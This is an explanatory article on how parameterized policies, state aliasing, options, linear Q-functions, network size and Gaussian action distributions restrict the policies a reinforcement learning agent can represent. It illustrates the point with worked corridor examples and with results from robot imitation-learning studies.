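# How parameterized policies, state aliasing without memory and options restrict the policies a reinforcement learning agent can represent

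## Policies and the full set an unrestricted agent can choose from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by trial and error, using numerical rewards. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or the controller of a chemical plant. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation it can distinguish from others. The agent learns by changing its policy to get more reward over time.

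Textbook theory assumes that an agent can adopt any policy, but in practice agents seldom can. Engineers often compute the policy from a formula or a neural network with far fewer adjustable numbers than there are situations, which makes it a parameterized policy. Sensors may return the same reading in two different places (state aliasing), and an agent without memory then has to treat both places alike. An agent may also have to act through ready-made sub-policies, called options, or reuse one learned sub-policy wherever a given subtask comes up. In all these cases, the agent can choose from fewer policies than the task allows. *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (Bowling and Veloso, 2011; first appeared in 2004) counts as a limitation "anything that can restrict the agent from learning or playing optimal policies".

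### The decision process

The usual model of a task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities, a reward and a discount. On each step, the agent in state s picks an action a. The environment then returns a reward, on average r(s, a), and moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treat this as a requirement on the state more than on the world, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

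The discount γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes a reward that arrives one step later worth γ times as much. The value V(s) of a policy π is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from state s onward if it follows π. Values obey the Bellman equation:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

In words, the value of a state is the expected reward for the next step plus the expected discounted value of the state that step leads to. Each state has one such equation, and when γ is below 1, these equations together have exactly one solution. For tasks that end, such as escaping a maze, γ can be 1.

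So far, we have assumed that the agent sees the state. The partially observable version of the model adds a set of observations O and an observation mechanism β(o | s), the probability of receiving observation o in state s. Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, treat the ordinary Markov decision process as the special case in which the observation is the state. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains that an agent in general keeps an internal state, updates it after each observation and acts on it, but that it needs to keep only the current observation when that observation already gives the state of the world.

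*Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) distinguishes several kinds of policy for an agent that receives observations instead of states. A general policy may depend on the whole history of observations and actions, while a memoryless policy depends only on the current observation. A memoryless policy is stationary if it also stays the same over time. A policy is deterministic if it always puts probability one on a single action.

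### A three-state corridor

Sutton and Barto's textbook also includes a corridor problem small enough to solve by hand. The corridor has three states in a row and a goal at the right-hand end. The agent starts in state 1, receives a reward of −1 for every step, and finishes the episode when it reaches the goal. It can choose right or left, but in state 2 the effects of these actions are swapped, so right moves it left and left moves it right.

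| State | "Right" leads to | "Left" leads to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1 (no movement) |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | goal | 2 |

In the textbook's version the agent cannot tell the three states apart. Suppose for now that it can, and let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be its probabilities of choosing right in states 1, 2 and 3. With γ = 1 the Bellman equations are:

V₁ = −1 + p₁V₂ + (1 − p₁)V₁

V₂ = −1 + p₂V₁ + (1 − p₂)V₃

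V₃ = −1 + (1 − p₃)V₂

The equation for V₁ rearranges to V₁ = V₂ − 1/p₁, which makes sense, since the agent needs 1/p₁ attempts on average to get out of state 1. Putting this and the expression for V₃ into the equation for V₂ gives V₂(1 − p₂)p₃ = −(2 − p₂ + p₂/p₁). The value from the start is therefore

V = −(2 − p₂ + p₂/p₁) / ((1 − p₂)p₃) − 1/p₁

The product (1 − p₂)p₃ is the chance of going straight from state 2 to the goal. If either this product or p₁ is zero, the agent never reaches the goal and the value is minus infinity.

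An agent that flips a fair coin in every state gets V = −10 − 2 = −12, so it needs twelve steps on average. An agent that chooses right, left and right in the three states (p₁ = 1, p₂ = 0, p₃ = 1) gets V = −2/1 − 1 = −3. No policy does better, because the goal is three moves away. The formula gives the same result, since V rises with p₁ and p₃ and falls with p₂.

### The full policy set

An agent that sees the true state and has no other limits can choose its action probabilities in each state independently. The full policy set is the set of all stationary stochastic policies. It is a Cartesian product with one factor per state, and each factor is the set of probability distributions over the actions. A distribution over |A| actions has |A| − 1 free parameters because the probabilities sum to one, so with |S| states the full set has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions.

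The corridor has three states and two actions, so its full policy set is a cube with coordinates p₁, p₂ and p₃. The cube's eight corners are the deterministic policies, and (1, 0, 1) is the only one of them that gets the agent from state 1 to the goal. When the available actions vary by state, each state adds one fewer free number than it has actions. Sutton and Barto describe a can-collecting robot that can search or wait when its battery is high and can search, wait or recharge when it is low, so its policy has 1 + 2 = 3 free numbers. The total can be very large in problems with many states, such as backgammon, which has about 10²⁰ by their figure.

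A stochastic policy randomizes at every step, whereas what Bowling and Veloso call a mixture draws one deterministic policy at the start and keeps to it. Describing every mixture takes on the order of |A| to the power |S| numbers, against |A||S| for stochastic policies, which is among their reasons for working with stochastic policies. The two can also behave very differently. In the corridor, a mixture of "always right" and "always left" never reaches the goal, because "always right" moves between states 1 and 2 forever and "always left" never leaves state 1. A stochastic policy that chooses left or right with equal probability at every step reaches the goal in twelve steps on average.

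An agent that sees the state doesn't need policies that depend on the past. Every finite Markov decision process has a memoryless deterministic policy that does at least as well as any other policy, including policies with memory, a result that Montúfar and colleagues trace to work by Richard Bellman (1957) and Ronald Howard (1960). In fact, a single such policy is best from every starting state.

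The reason lies in the Bellman optimality equation, which replaces the average over actions with a maximum:

V⋆(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V⋆(s′) ]

Any policy that picks only maximizing actions in each state is optimal, so a deterministic policy that picks one such action per state is enough. In the corridor, the optimal values of states 1, 2 and 3 are −3, −2 and −1. In state 2, going left gives a reward of −1 and leads to state 3, whose value is −1, for a total of −2. Going right gives the same reward but leads back to state 1, whose value is −3, for a total of −4. This comparison depends on the agent's choices in states 1 and 3 only through the values of those states.

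Bowling and Veloso give another argument that makes it easier to see what the result depends on. Suppose one policy were best from state s and a different one best from state s′. A new policy could copy, in each state, whichever of the two has the higher value there, and it would be at least as good as both from every state. This argument requires that the agent can follow the new policy, which is always true when it can choose from the full set.

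### Restricted policy sets

A restricted policy set contains the policies an agent can represent when it cannot represent every policy in the full set. Bowling and Veloso define it as a non-empty, compact subset of the full set. Because action probabilities are bounded, compactness only requires that if a sequence of policies in the set approaches a limit, the limit is also in the set.

A set of policies that does not contain its limits may have no best policy. In the corridor, one such set is all policies whose probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. The policy (0.99, 0.01, 0.99) has a value of about −3.05, and policies closer to (1, 0, 1) have values arbitrarily close to −3, but none reaches it. If the agent must instead give each action a probability of at least 0.05, perhaps so that it keeps exploring, the set does contain its limits. Its best policy is (0.95, 0.05, 0.95), with a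 value of about −3.27.

Restrictions on policies differ in whether they tie the action probabilities in one state to those in another, as a two-state example shows. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) uses a process with a left state and a right state. From either state, the action "left" leads to the left state and "right" leads to the right state. Let x be the probability of choosing right in the left state, and y the probability of choosing right in the right state. An unrestricted agent can choose any x and y from 0 to 1, so the full policy set is the unit square.

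Requiring every action to have probability at least 0.05 shrinks the square to a smaller square. This restriction is statewise because it limits x and y separately, so what the agent does in the left state doesn't affect its options in the right state. Hardwired behaviour, such as a robot always stopping when an obstacle is near, is also statewise because it fixes one coordinate without restricting the others.

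DeWeese and Qu study an agent with a single parameter θ, its probability of going right in both states. Its policies form the diagonal of the square, x = y, so the restriction is coupled: choosing x determines y. A faulty sensor can have the same effect. In a two-state example by Montúfar and colleagues, the sensor gives either of two readings with equal probability, whatever the state. The agent can choose any action probabilities for each reading, so its policies over readings fill a square, but the resulting policies over the true states form only a line.

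A restriction couples states if swapping two permitted policies' behaviour in one state can produce a policy that is not permitted. In the smaller square, such a swap always produces permitted policies. On the diagonal, "always left" is the point (0, 0) and "always right" is (1, 1), and swapping their behaviour in one state gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are both off the line.

A set's size and convexity don't determine whether it passes this test. Fixing the action in one state leaves only an edge of the square, as thin as the diagonal, while requiring x and y to differ by at most 0.1 couples the states but leaves a band with some width. The diagonal also couples the states, yet it is convex, because averaging two of its policies with the same weight in both states gives another policy on the diagonal. Bowling and Veloso therefore define a stronger property, statewise convexity, which requires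 the set to be a product of convex sets, one per state. Equivalently, the averaging weight can differ between states without taking the result outside the set.

The copying argument still works under a statewise convex restriction, so some permitted policy is best from every state. The argument fails when the restriction couples the choices in different states. A coupled set does not in general contain a policy that is best from every state, so Bowling and Veloso look only for the highest value from a given starting state. Changing the rewards and transitions while leaving the agent free in each state also cannot reproduce a coupled set.

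### What an agent can represent and what it learns

Bowling and Veloso's definition of a limitation covers both learning and playing a policy. If a policy is missing from the set available to the agent, no amount of training will produce it. Even if the policy is in the set, the learning method may not find it.

The example from DeWeese and Qu isolates a failure of learning. They count costs, so lower is better. Changing state costs 2, staying in the left state costs 1 and staying in the right state costs nothing. The discount is 0.8, and the agent starts in the left state with probability 0.6. Always going right is the best policy in the entire square, and it lies on the diagonal at θ = 1, so the restriction costs this agent nothing. Solving the Bellman equations along the diagonal gives the expected cost

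J(θ) = 5.4 + 7.8θ − 12θ²

The cost is 5.4 at θ = 0, where the policy always goes left. It rises to a peak of about 6.7 near θ = 0.32, then falls to 1.2 at θ = 1, the best policy. A method that changes θ in small steps, each lowering the cost, reaches the best policy if it starts to the right of the peak. If it starts to the left, it ends at θ = 0, where the cost is more than four times as high.

The slope at θ = 0 is misleading because it reflects only single deviations. An agent that nearly always goes left and once goes right incurs a penalty of 2 for crossing over and another 2 for returning on its next step. Going right is beneficial only if the agent does it several times in a row. For small θ, the probability of two such moves is of order θ², so it contributes nothing to the derivative at θ = 0. The restricted policy set still contains the best policy, but the restriction can keep gradient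 methods from reaching it. DeWeese and Qu note that gradient methods do converge to an optimal policy when the policy set is unrestricted and the starting states are varied enough to cover the process.

Much of learning theory assumes realizability, meaning that the policy class contains an optimal policy or something close to one. Agnostic learning drops this assumption. In *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025) aim to match the best policy in the given class, even if that policy is far from optimal. Their guarantees still require the class to be convex and to satisfy a condition on gradients that excludes traps like the one at θ = 0.

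A small policy class can still contain a good policy. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* mentions that a strong backgammon program may play badly in a large fraction of all positions with little effect on its results, because those positions never arise against experts. The thesis *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that an optimal policy may have a short description even when the environment's dynamics or the optimal values are very complex. Any class of value functions can be converted into a policy class of the same size by taking the greedy policy for each value function, but a policy class cannot generally be converted into a class of value functions.

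## Parameterized policies and function approximation

Each setting of a parameterized policy's parameters gives one point in the full policy set, and varying the parameters traces out a line, a surface or a higher-dimensional shape. DeWeese and Qu's agent has a single probability of going right, so its policies form the diagonal of a square. When the formula is smooth and has fewer parameters than the full set has dimensions, the policies it can represent have zero volume in the full set, so a policy drawn at random from that set will almost certainly not be one of them.

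The set of policies that a parameterized formula can represent nearly always couples states, and Bowling and Veloso explain why. A restriction that applies to each state separately and has few parameters can leave only a few states free, and must fix the action probabilities in all the others. A formula with fewer parameters than states must therefore couple some states if it lets behaviour vary in all of them.

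### The softmax-linear policy

The standard small formula starts from features. A feature vector x(s, a) is a list of d numbers that describe taking action a in state s. The agent has a weight vector θ of the same length, and its preference for an action is the weighted sum θ·x(s, a) = θ₁x₁(s, a) + … + θ_d x_d(s, a). The softmax function turns these preferences into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(θ·x(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(θ·x(s, b))

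The exponential makes every term positive, and the denominator makes the probabilities in each state sum to one. Dividing the probabilities of two actions and taking the logarithm gives a simpler relation:

log [ π(a | s) / π(b | s) ] = θ·( x(s, a) − x(s, b) )

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a against b. It depends only on differences between the actions' features, so a feature with the same value for every action in a state cancels out. The log-odds are also linear in θ, so the softmax-linear policies form a flat set when we describe them by their log-odds. The dimension of this set is the number of linearly independent feature differences, which is at most d. The set is usually curved when we describe the policies by their probabilities.

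With one feature for each state-action pair, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, the formula has |S||A| weights. Adding the same constant to all the weights of one state doesn't change the policy, so there are |S|(|A| − 1) degrees of freedom, as many as in the full policy set. A policy can use fewer weights when many states share features. For example, on a grid of 100 by 100 cells where the agent can move in four directions, the full policy set has 30,000 dimensions. If the features of each cell are its row, its column and a constant, and each action has its own three weights, the policy has 12 weights and 9 degrees of freedom.

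Because cells share features, an agent that changes the weight on the row number to act better in one cell also changes its preferences in nearly every other cell. Two states with identical features always get identical action probabilities, so the states are aliased. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) gives an example in which the learner cannot distinguish such a pair from a single state with random rewards.

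### The corridor with position as the only feature

Suppose the agent in the three-state corridor knows its position x (1, 2 or 3), and its log-odds of moving right rather than left are a + bx. This policy class has two parameters, a and b, while the full policy set has three dimensions. A straight line crosses zero at most once, so the agent's preference can switch between right and left at most once along the corridor. The best policy is right, left, right, which switches twice, so the agent cannot represent it.

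The agent can approximate six of the eight deterministic policies arbitrarily closely, all except right-left-right and left-right-left. In a corridor with n states, it could approximate 2n of the 2ⁿ deterministic policies this closely. For 20 states, that is 40 out of more than a million.

The agent also can't set intermediate probabilities independently in the three states. State 2 lies halfway between states 1 and 3, so its log-odds are always the average of theirs. An agent that goes right with probability 0.9 in states 1 and 3 must do the same in state 2, where going right takes it back to the start. It then needs more than 24 steps on average to reach the goal.

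The agent's policies form a curved sheet in the cube of all policies. The sheet's border runs along six of the cube's twelve edges and through the six corners that the agent can approach, including "always right" and "always left". The two missing corners lie on opposite sides of the sheet, and they are the policies we get by switching the action in state 2 of "always right" or "always left". Switching it in "always right" gives right, left, right, so the coupling removes the policy that the agent needs.

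The best policy on the sheet has an exact solution. Let m be the odds of right in state 2, meaning the probability of right divided by the probability of left, and let k be the factor by which the odds grow from one position to the next. The odds in the three states are then m/k, m and mk. Substituting these into the earlier formula for the value gives the expected number of steps:

−V = 3 + 2m + 1/m + (1 + 1/m)(k + 2/k)

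For any m, k + 2/k is smallest at k = √2. Substituting this value leaves 3 + 2√2 + 2m + (1 + 2√2)/m, which is smallest at m ≈ 1.38. The agent then goes right with probabilities of about 0.49, 0.58 and 0.66 and needs 11.36 steps on average, for a value of about −11.4.

The agent gains little from knowing its position. The best policy that ignores position (k = 1) has a value of about −11.7, while an agent with the full policy set gets −3. No policy on the sheet's border reaches the goal from state 1, so the agent must randomize in every state.

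### Better features

A squared feature removes the problem. With log-odds a + bx + cx², the agent can choose any log-odds it wants in the three states. The choice z(2x² − 8x + 7), for example, gives z, −z and z. Writing ε for e^(−z), the expected number of steps is

−V = 3 + 5ε + 3ε² + ε³

This is 12 at z = 0, where the agent chooses at random. It falls to about 3.73 at z = 2 and about 3.03 at z = 5. As z grows, the value approaches −3.

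The squared feature brings the number of parameters up to three, as many as the full policy set has, so the formula no longer reduces it. The agent could instead use a single feature that equals 1 in states 1 and 3 and −1 in state 2, perhaps from a sensor that detects whether the actions are swapped. With z as the only weight, the agent can express the same policies, which now form a straight line through the cube from (left, right, left) to (right, left, right). This one-parameter set includes policies with values close to −3, while no policy in the two-parameter set based on position has a value above −11.4.

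Features can be useful even when they predict rewards poorly. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studies softmax-linear policies, which it calls log-linear, in tasks with a single state and more actions than features. In one example, four actions have rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6, and their feature vectors are (0, −2), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 0). The weights (−1, −1) give preferences of 2, 1, −1 and −2, which rank the actions correctly. Multiplying both weights by a large number puts nearly all the probability on the best action.

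A weighted sum of the same features predicts the rewards poorly. Its least-squares predictions for the four actions are 4.4, −0.8, −2.2 and 1.6. The approximation error (the square root of the summed squared errors) is about 14.2, although even the worst policy in this task earns only 3 less than the best. Mei and colleagues nevertheless prove that gradient ascent converges to the best action from any starting weights. They conclude that approximation error, the usual measure of how well features suit a task, does not determine whether such methods succeed. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) also identifies as a key requirement that some weighted sum of the features must rank the actions in the same order as their rewards.

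### Limits and averages

A softmax policy with finite weights is never fully deterministic, because the exponential of a finite number is never zero. With two actions, the less preferred one has probability 1/(1 + e^h), where h is the log-odds of the other. Reducing that probability to 1% takes log-odds of about 4.6, and each further tenfold reduction requires about 2.3 more.

The corridor with the squared feature therefore has no best policy, and the set of policies fails Bowling and Veloso's compactness condition. A designer can restore compactness by adding the limiting policies to the set or by capping the size of the weights. For instance, with the single swap-detecting feature and a cap of 5 on its weight, the best policy has a value of about −3.03. The agent whose only feature is position has a best policy even without a cap, because that policy uses finite weights.

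Averaging two softmax policies can also give a policy outside the set. Take two agents that use position as their only feature:

| | Log-odds of right in states 1, 2, 3 | Probability of right | Expected steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First policy | 2, −2, −6 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.002 | 927 |
| Second policy | −6, −2, 2 | 0.002, 0.12, 0.88 | 469 |
| Average of the probabilities | −0.23, −2, −0.23 | 0.44, 0.12, 0.44 | 7.8 |
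| Average of the parameters | −2, −2, −2 | 0.12, 0.12, 0.12 | 36 |

The first policy gets out of state 1 easily but almost always turns back in state 3, and the second gets stuck in state 1. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that does both parts of the journey tolerably well and is better than every policy in the set. This policy is outside the set, because its log-odds in state 2 are not halfway between its log-odds in states 1 and 3. Averaging the parameters instead always gives a policy in the set, because the set is flat in log-odds, but here that policy is much worse.

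An agent could follow the averaged policy by flipping a coin at every step to choose between the two policies. If it flips the coin only once, at the start of the episode, it needs 698 steps on average.

The set of representable policies can fail to be convex even in a task with one state. In the four-action example from Mei and colleagues, the agent can put nearly all its probability on the first action or nearly all on the third, but it cannot split the probability evenly between those two and ignore the others. An even split requires the second weight to be zero. The first weight then raises the preference for either the second action or the fourth, and the first and third actions together never get more than about 51% of the probability.

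Sherman and colleagues' guarantees for agnostic learning, which need a convex class, therefore do not directly cover sets like these.

### Agents that learn values

Many agents derive their policy from an estimated Q-function instead of an explicit policy formula. Q(s, a) is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. In each state, the agent follows the greedy policy for Q, which chooses the action with the highest estimate. If the agent keeps a separate estimate for every state-action pair, its greedy policy can be any deterministic policy. If it computes Q from a formula with few parameters, it can follow only the policies that are greedy for some setting of those parameters.

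*Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) gives an example with four states in a row and two actions. The first action ends the episode, but in the first state it earns a reward of 0.3 and has a 10% chance of moving the agent straight to the last state instead. The second action moves the agent one state along and earns a reward of 2 in the last state. The best policy takes the second action in every state and is worth 2.

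The Q-function has two weights. In states 2 and 3, it gives the first action a value of 0. It gives the second action a value of 0.8θ₁ in state 2 and −θ₁ in state 3. A greedy policy therefore can't choose the second action in both states, because choosing it in state 2 requires a positive θ₁ and choosing it in state 3 requires a negative one. The best greedy policy that the Q-function can represent takes the first action at the start and the second action in the last state, for a value of 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

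The same thing happens in the corridor if Q is linear in position for each action, with Q(x, right) = a₁ + b₁x and Q(x, left) = a₂ + b₂x. The greedy choice depends only on the sign of the difference between the two lines, which is itself a straight line, so the preference can switch at most once. The four parameters can thus produce only six greedy policies, none of which reaches the goal from state 1.

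This count assumes, as Lu and colleagues do, that the agent breaks ties by a fixed rule. It also assumes that the rule favours the same action in every state. If the agent instead breaks ties at random, it can reach the goal by setting all its Q-values equal, which makes it act randomly in every state.

Agents that learn values usually take some random actions in order to explore. Suppose that on 10% of steps the agent picks an action at random, so that it takes the greedy action with probability 0.95. All six policies then reach the goal eventually:

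| Greedy action in states 1, 2, 3 | Without random actions, the agent | Value with 10% random actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| left, left, right | stays in state 1 | −23.3 |
| right, left, left | moves between states 2 and 3 | −43.2 |
| right, right, right | moves between states 1 and 2 | −44.2 |
| left, left, left | stays in state 1 | −82.1 |
| left, right, right | stays in state 1 | −442.1 |
| right, right, left | moves between states 1 and 2 | −821.1 |

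Under the best of these policies, the agent stays in state 1 for an average of 20 steps until a random action moves it out, and then it usually goes straight to the goal. This policy's value of −23.3 is about twice as bad as the −11.4 of the best softmax policy based on position.

However, the comparison depends on the amount of randomness. With 56% random actions, left, left, right takes 8.8 steps on average, fewer than any softmax policy based on position. The agent then goes right with probabilities of about 0.28, 0.28 and 0.72 in the three states. A softmax policy based on position cannot represent these probabilities, because its log-odds are linear in position and so cannot be equal in the first two states and higher in the third. Neither set of policies contains the other.

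A Q-function that is close to the optimal one can still have a bad greedy policy. In the corridor, the optimal values in the three states are −3, −4 and −1 for going right and −4, −2 and −3 for going left. Fitting a straight line to each set by least squares gives about −3.67, −2.67 and −1.67 for right and −3.5, −3 and −2.5 for left. No estimate is off by more than 1.33, but the greedy policy goes left in the first state and right in the other two, which has a value of −442 with 10% random actions. In the four-action example from Mei and colleagues, the fit was far worse, but its greedy choice was still the best action.

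Limited Q-functions can still express very good policies. Lu and colleagues tested a linear Q-function with four random features on a four-by-four grid with four actions, where the full policy set has 48 dimensions. They developed an algorithm to find the best expressible greedy policy by tracking which combinations of action choices are possible. Its policies had values comparable to the global optimum, whereas standard methods with the same features ended with a value of zero in nine of ten trials. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) likewise shows that value-based learning can settle on an arbitrarily bad policy even when the optimal one is expressible.

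### Neural networks of a fixed size

Neural networks can replace the weighted sum of features in both the softmax formula and the Q-function. In its usual form, the universal approximation theorem states that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any margin of error above zero, some network with one hidden layer stays within that margin of the function everywhere in the region. The size of this network depends on the function and the margin, so a network of fixed size can still restrict which policies the agent can represent, although the theorem is often taken to mean that neural networks remove this restriction.

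For a finite task, the theorem guarantees that some sufficiently large network can represent an optimal policy. In the corridor, the smallest gap between the optimal values of the two actions in any state is 1, so if a Q-function is always within less than 0.5 of the optimal values, its greedy policy is optimal. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the network an engineer has already built is large enough, or that training will find the right weights.

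The corridor shows the difference between one hidden unit and two. Suppose that each unit is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, and that the network computes the log-odds of right from the position x. With one unit, the log-odds are v·max(0, wx + u) + c. They are constant on one side of some point and follow a straight line on the other, so they can change sign at most once, and right, left, right remains out of reach. With two units the network can compute

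2·max(0, 2 − x) + 2·max(0, x − 2) − 1

which equals 1, −1 and 1 in the three states. Multiplying this by a growing constant brings the value as close to −3 as desired.

A longer corridor of the same kind needs more than two units. A single layer of n such units gives a curve with at most n + 1 straight pieces, and each piece changes sign at most once. If a corridor has 1,000 states and every second one swaps the actions, the best policy switches actions 999 times, so the network needs at least 998 units.

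The general measure of this capacity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of yes-or-no choices that a class of functions can make in every possible combination. It is 2 for the corridor agent whose Q-values are linear in position, because the agent can have any combination of greedy actions in any two states, but not in all three. *ConQUR* (Su, Ooi et al., 2020) gives a VC dimension of d for the greedy policies of a linear Q-function with d features, and a bound of order WL log W for those of a ReLU network with W weights and L layers.

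The bound for networks is large but finite. Lu and colleagues point out that if a class of greedy policies has finite VC dimension d, there is a set of d + 1 action choices that no single policy in the class can make together. A bigger network has a larger d, and in a small task it may be able to represent every deterministic policy. In backgammon, a network with a billion weights has about one weight for every hundred billion states. It therefore cannot represent most of the possible policies, though it may still play well.

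## What restricted policy forms cost in robots and language models

For the three-state corridor, we can list the policies an agent can represent and compute their values. This is impossible for a robot arm or a language model, so researchers train policies of different forms on the same task and compare their scores. If a restricted form scores as well as a more flexible one, it can represent a policy at least as good as the one training found with the flexible form. A lower score is harder to interpret, because the restricted form may be unable to represent a good policy, or training may have failed to find one.

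### One Gaussian and two good actions

A robot's actions are usually continuous quantities such as joint angles or speeds. The usual policy for such actions is Gaussian. In each state s, a network computes a mean μ(s) and covariance Σ(s), and the agent draws its action from the normal distribution with those parameters. This distribution has a single peak, at the mean.

*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an obstacle that an agent can pass on the left or on the right. If half the demonstrations steer at about −1 and half at about +1, each group with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. Although 95% of the demonstrations lie within 0.2 of either good action, only 19% of the Gaussian's probability does, and 38% lies within 0.5 of straight ahead. A policy that outputs a single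 action and minimizes the squared error steers at the average, 0, and always drives into the obstacle.

A flow policy avoids this by moving random noise to an action in several steps. During training, the learner mixes a demonstrated action a with Gaussian noise z to get x = ta + (1 − t)z, where t runs from 0 to 1. A network learns to predict the direction a − z from x, t and the observation. To act, the agent draws new noise and follows the predicted directions from t = 0 to t = 1. If we ignore the small spread around −1 and +1, the best possible prediction in the obstacle example is

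v(x, t) = [ tanh( tx / (1 − t)² ) − x ] / (1 − t)

The tanh term is the average of the demonstrated actions that could have produced x. At t = 0 it is zero, so every point first moves toward the middle. As t grows, it approaches +1 for positive x and −1 for negative x, so half of the noise samples end up at each good action. This requires several steps, because a single full step from t = 0 always lands on the mean.

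Diffusion policies also turn noise into actions step by step. According to the survey, both kinds of policy can approximate any smooth distribution and differ only in how they move probability from noise to actions.

Requiring a Gaussian policy restricts the action distribution in each state separately, although the network that computes the means and covariances usually also links the distributions across states. An agent that sees the true state doesn't need a distribution with two peaks, since always passing on the left works as well as alternating sides. *Mean Flow Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Gaussian policies are sufficient in theory, because some optimal policy is deterministic and a narrow Gaussian can come as close to it as desired. The paper argues that the restriction instead hurts exploration, since a Gaussian tries actions in only one region at a time.

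*Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of how this can trap an agent. The good actions are at β and −β, but the agent starts with a Gaussian policy centred on 0 and has few samples near either. Its estimate of an action's value is roughly −νa² for a positive constant ν, which favours actions near 0. Each update keeps the mean at 0 and shrinks the variance, so the agent tries the good actions even less often. The same algorithm doesn't get stuck this way with an unrestricted policy class. The Gaussian class does include a narrow Gaussian centred on β, so the agent fails only because its learning method doesn't find that policy.

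### Comparisons on robot tasks

Flow and diffusion policies became popular in robotics because they often scored better than simpler policies, and many researchers credited their ability to represent several good actions. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) tested this explanation on 28 benchmarks of behaviour cloning, where a policy learns to imitate demonstrations without using rewards. The paper compared flow policies with regression policies, which output a single action. Earlier comparisons had often given the flow policies better networks, so the paper used the same architectures for both.

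With this control in place, the two kinds of policy did about equally well on most tasks. Flow policies were more than 5% better on only a handful, mainly tasks that need high precision, such as hanging a tool on a frame. So on most of the benchmarks, some deterministic policy is about as good as the flow policy. Some of the ties are weak evidence because the task is easy. For example, the flow policy succeeds 97% of the time on the Push-T benchmark and 99% of the time on Kitchen.

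Pan and colleagues then checked whether the flow policies had learned more than one good action for the same situation. They sampled many actions in situations chosen to be ambiguous, such as a T-shaped block that the robot could push around from either side, and the actions formed a single cluster each time. They also replaced each random action with the average of 64 samples, which would fail in the obstacle example. Success fell only from 97% to 95% on Push-T, from 99% to 97% on Kitchen and from 80% to 76% on Tool-Hang. They suggest that demonstrations rarely contain two conflicting actions for nearly the same observation, because observations have many dimensions and demonstrations are few. A deterministic policy can then go left after one observation and right after a slightly different one.

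To remove the randomness from the demonstrations, Pan and colleagues collected new data from a flow policy that they ran without noise, and trained both kinds of policy on it. Flow policies succeeded 72% of the time and regression policies 64%, compared with 78% and 58% with the original human demonstrations. The gap shrank from 20 points to 8, so variation in the human data may explain a good part of the original gap, although the new data also differ in other ways.

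To find out what explains the rest, Pan and colleagues built a policy that makes two passes through the network. The first pass predicts an action from the observation, and the second refines that action, using 0.9 times the first prediction as an extra input. In training, the second pass receives 0.9 times the demonstrated action plus a little noise. Although the finished policy is deterministic, it essentially matched the flow policies. On LIBERO-10, a set of long manipulation tasks, it succeeded 82.2% of the time, compared with 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for regression with a squared-error loss. Training with noise alone did no better than regression, and refinement without noise did worse.

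The deterministic set therefore contains a good policy even for the precise tasks, and the two-pass training makes it easier to find. The two passes also give the network more computation, which might let it represent sharper responses to the observation. Pan and colleagues tested this for flow policies by measuring how strongly actions change when the observation changes slightly. Regression policies were more sensitive than flow policies on every task measured, so a lack of sharpness doesn't explain their lower scores. All three kinds of policy had the same error on held-out demonstrations. Pan and colleagues attribute the difference in scores to how the policies behave after the robot drifts into situations the demonstrations don't cover.

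Saied, Vernade and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies*, began with two large robot models that already used flow policies, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5. Both models produce actions in sequences of sixteen. The researchers fitted Gaussians to these actions at 300 fixed observations per model. The error was close to what limited sampling alone would cause for Xiaomi's model, and somewhat larger for GR00T.

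They then froze each network and replaced only its last layer with a small component that computes a Gaussian. The table gives success rates on 50 simulated household tasks, with 2,500 runs per policy.

| Policy | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | GR00T N1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original flow policy | 58.2% | 23.1% |
| Gaussian | 57.6% | 21.9% |
| Mean of the Gaussian | 56.6% | 19.7% |

The Gaussian versions lose about one point or less, which could be due to chance given the number of runs. They also generate actions 1.9 and 1.6 times as fast, because they need only one pass through the action network. But GR00T's success rate on multi-step tasks it had seen in training fell from 15.4% to 11.8%, a drop of about twice the standard error.

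These tasks were hard for both models, so the result is good evidence that the Gaussian set contains policies nearly as good as the originals. It doesn't show that training a Gaussian policy from scratch would find them, because flow training had already shaped the frozen networks.

A robot whose policy is a Gaussian at each decision can still do the whole task in more than one way. Saied and colleagues observed successful runs in which the robot started from the same point but moved the objects in different orders. A small random difference early on can lead to a different state, where the policy has a different mean.

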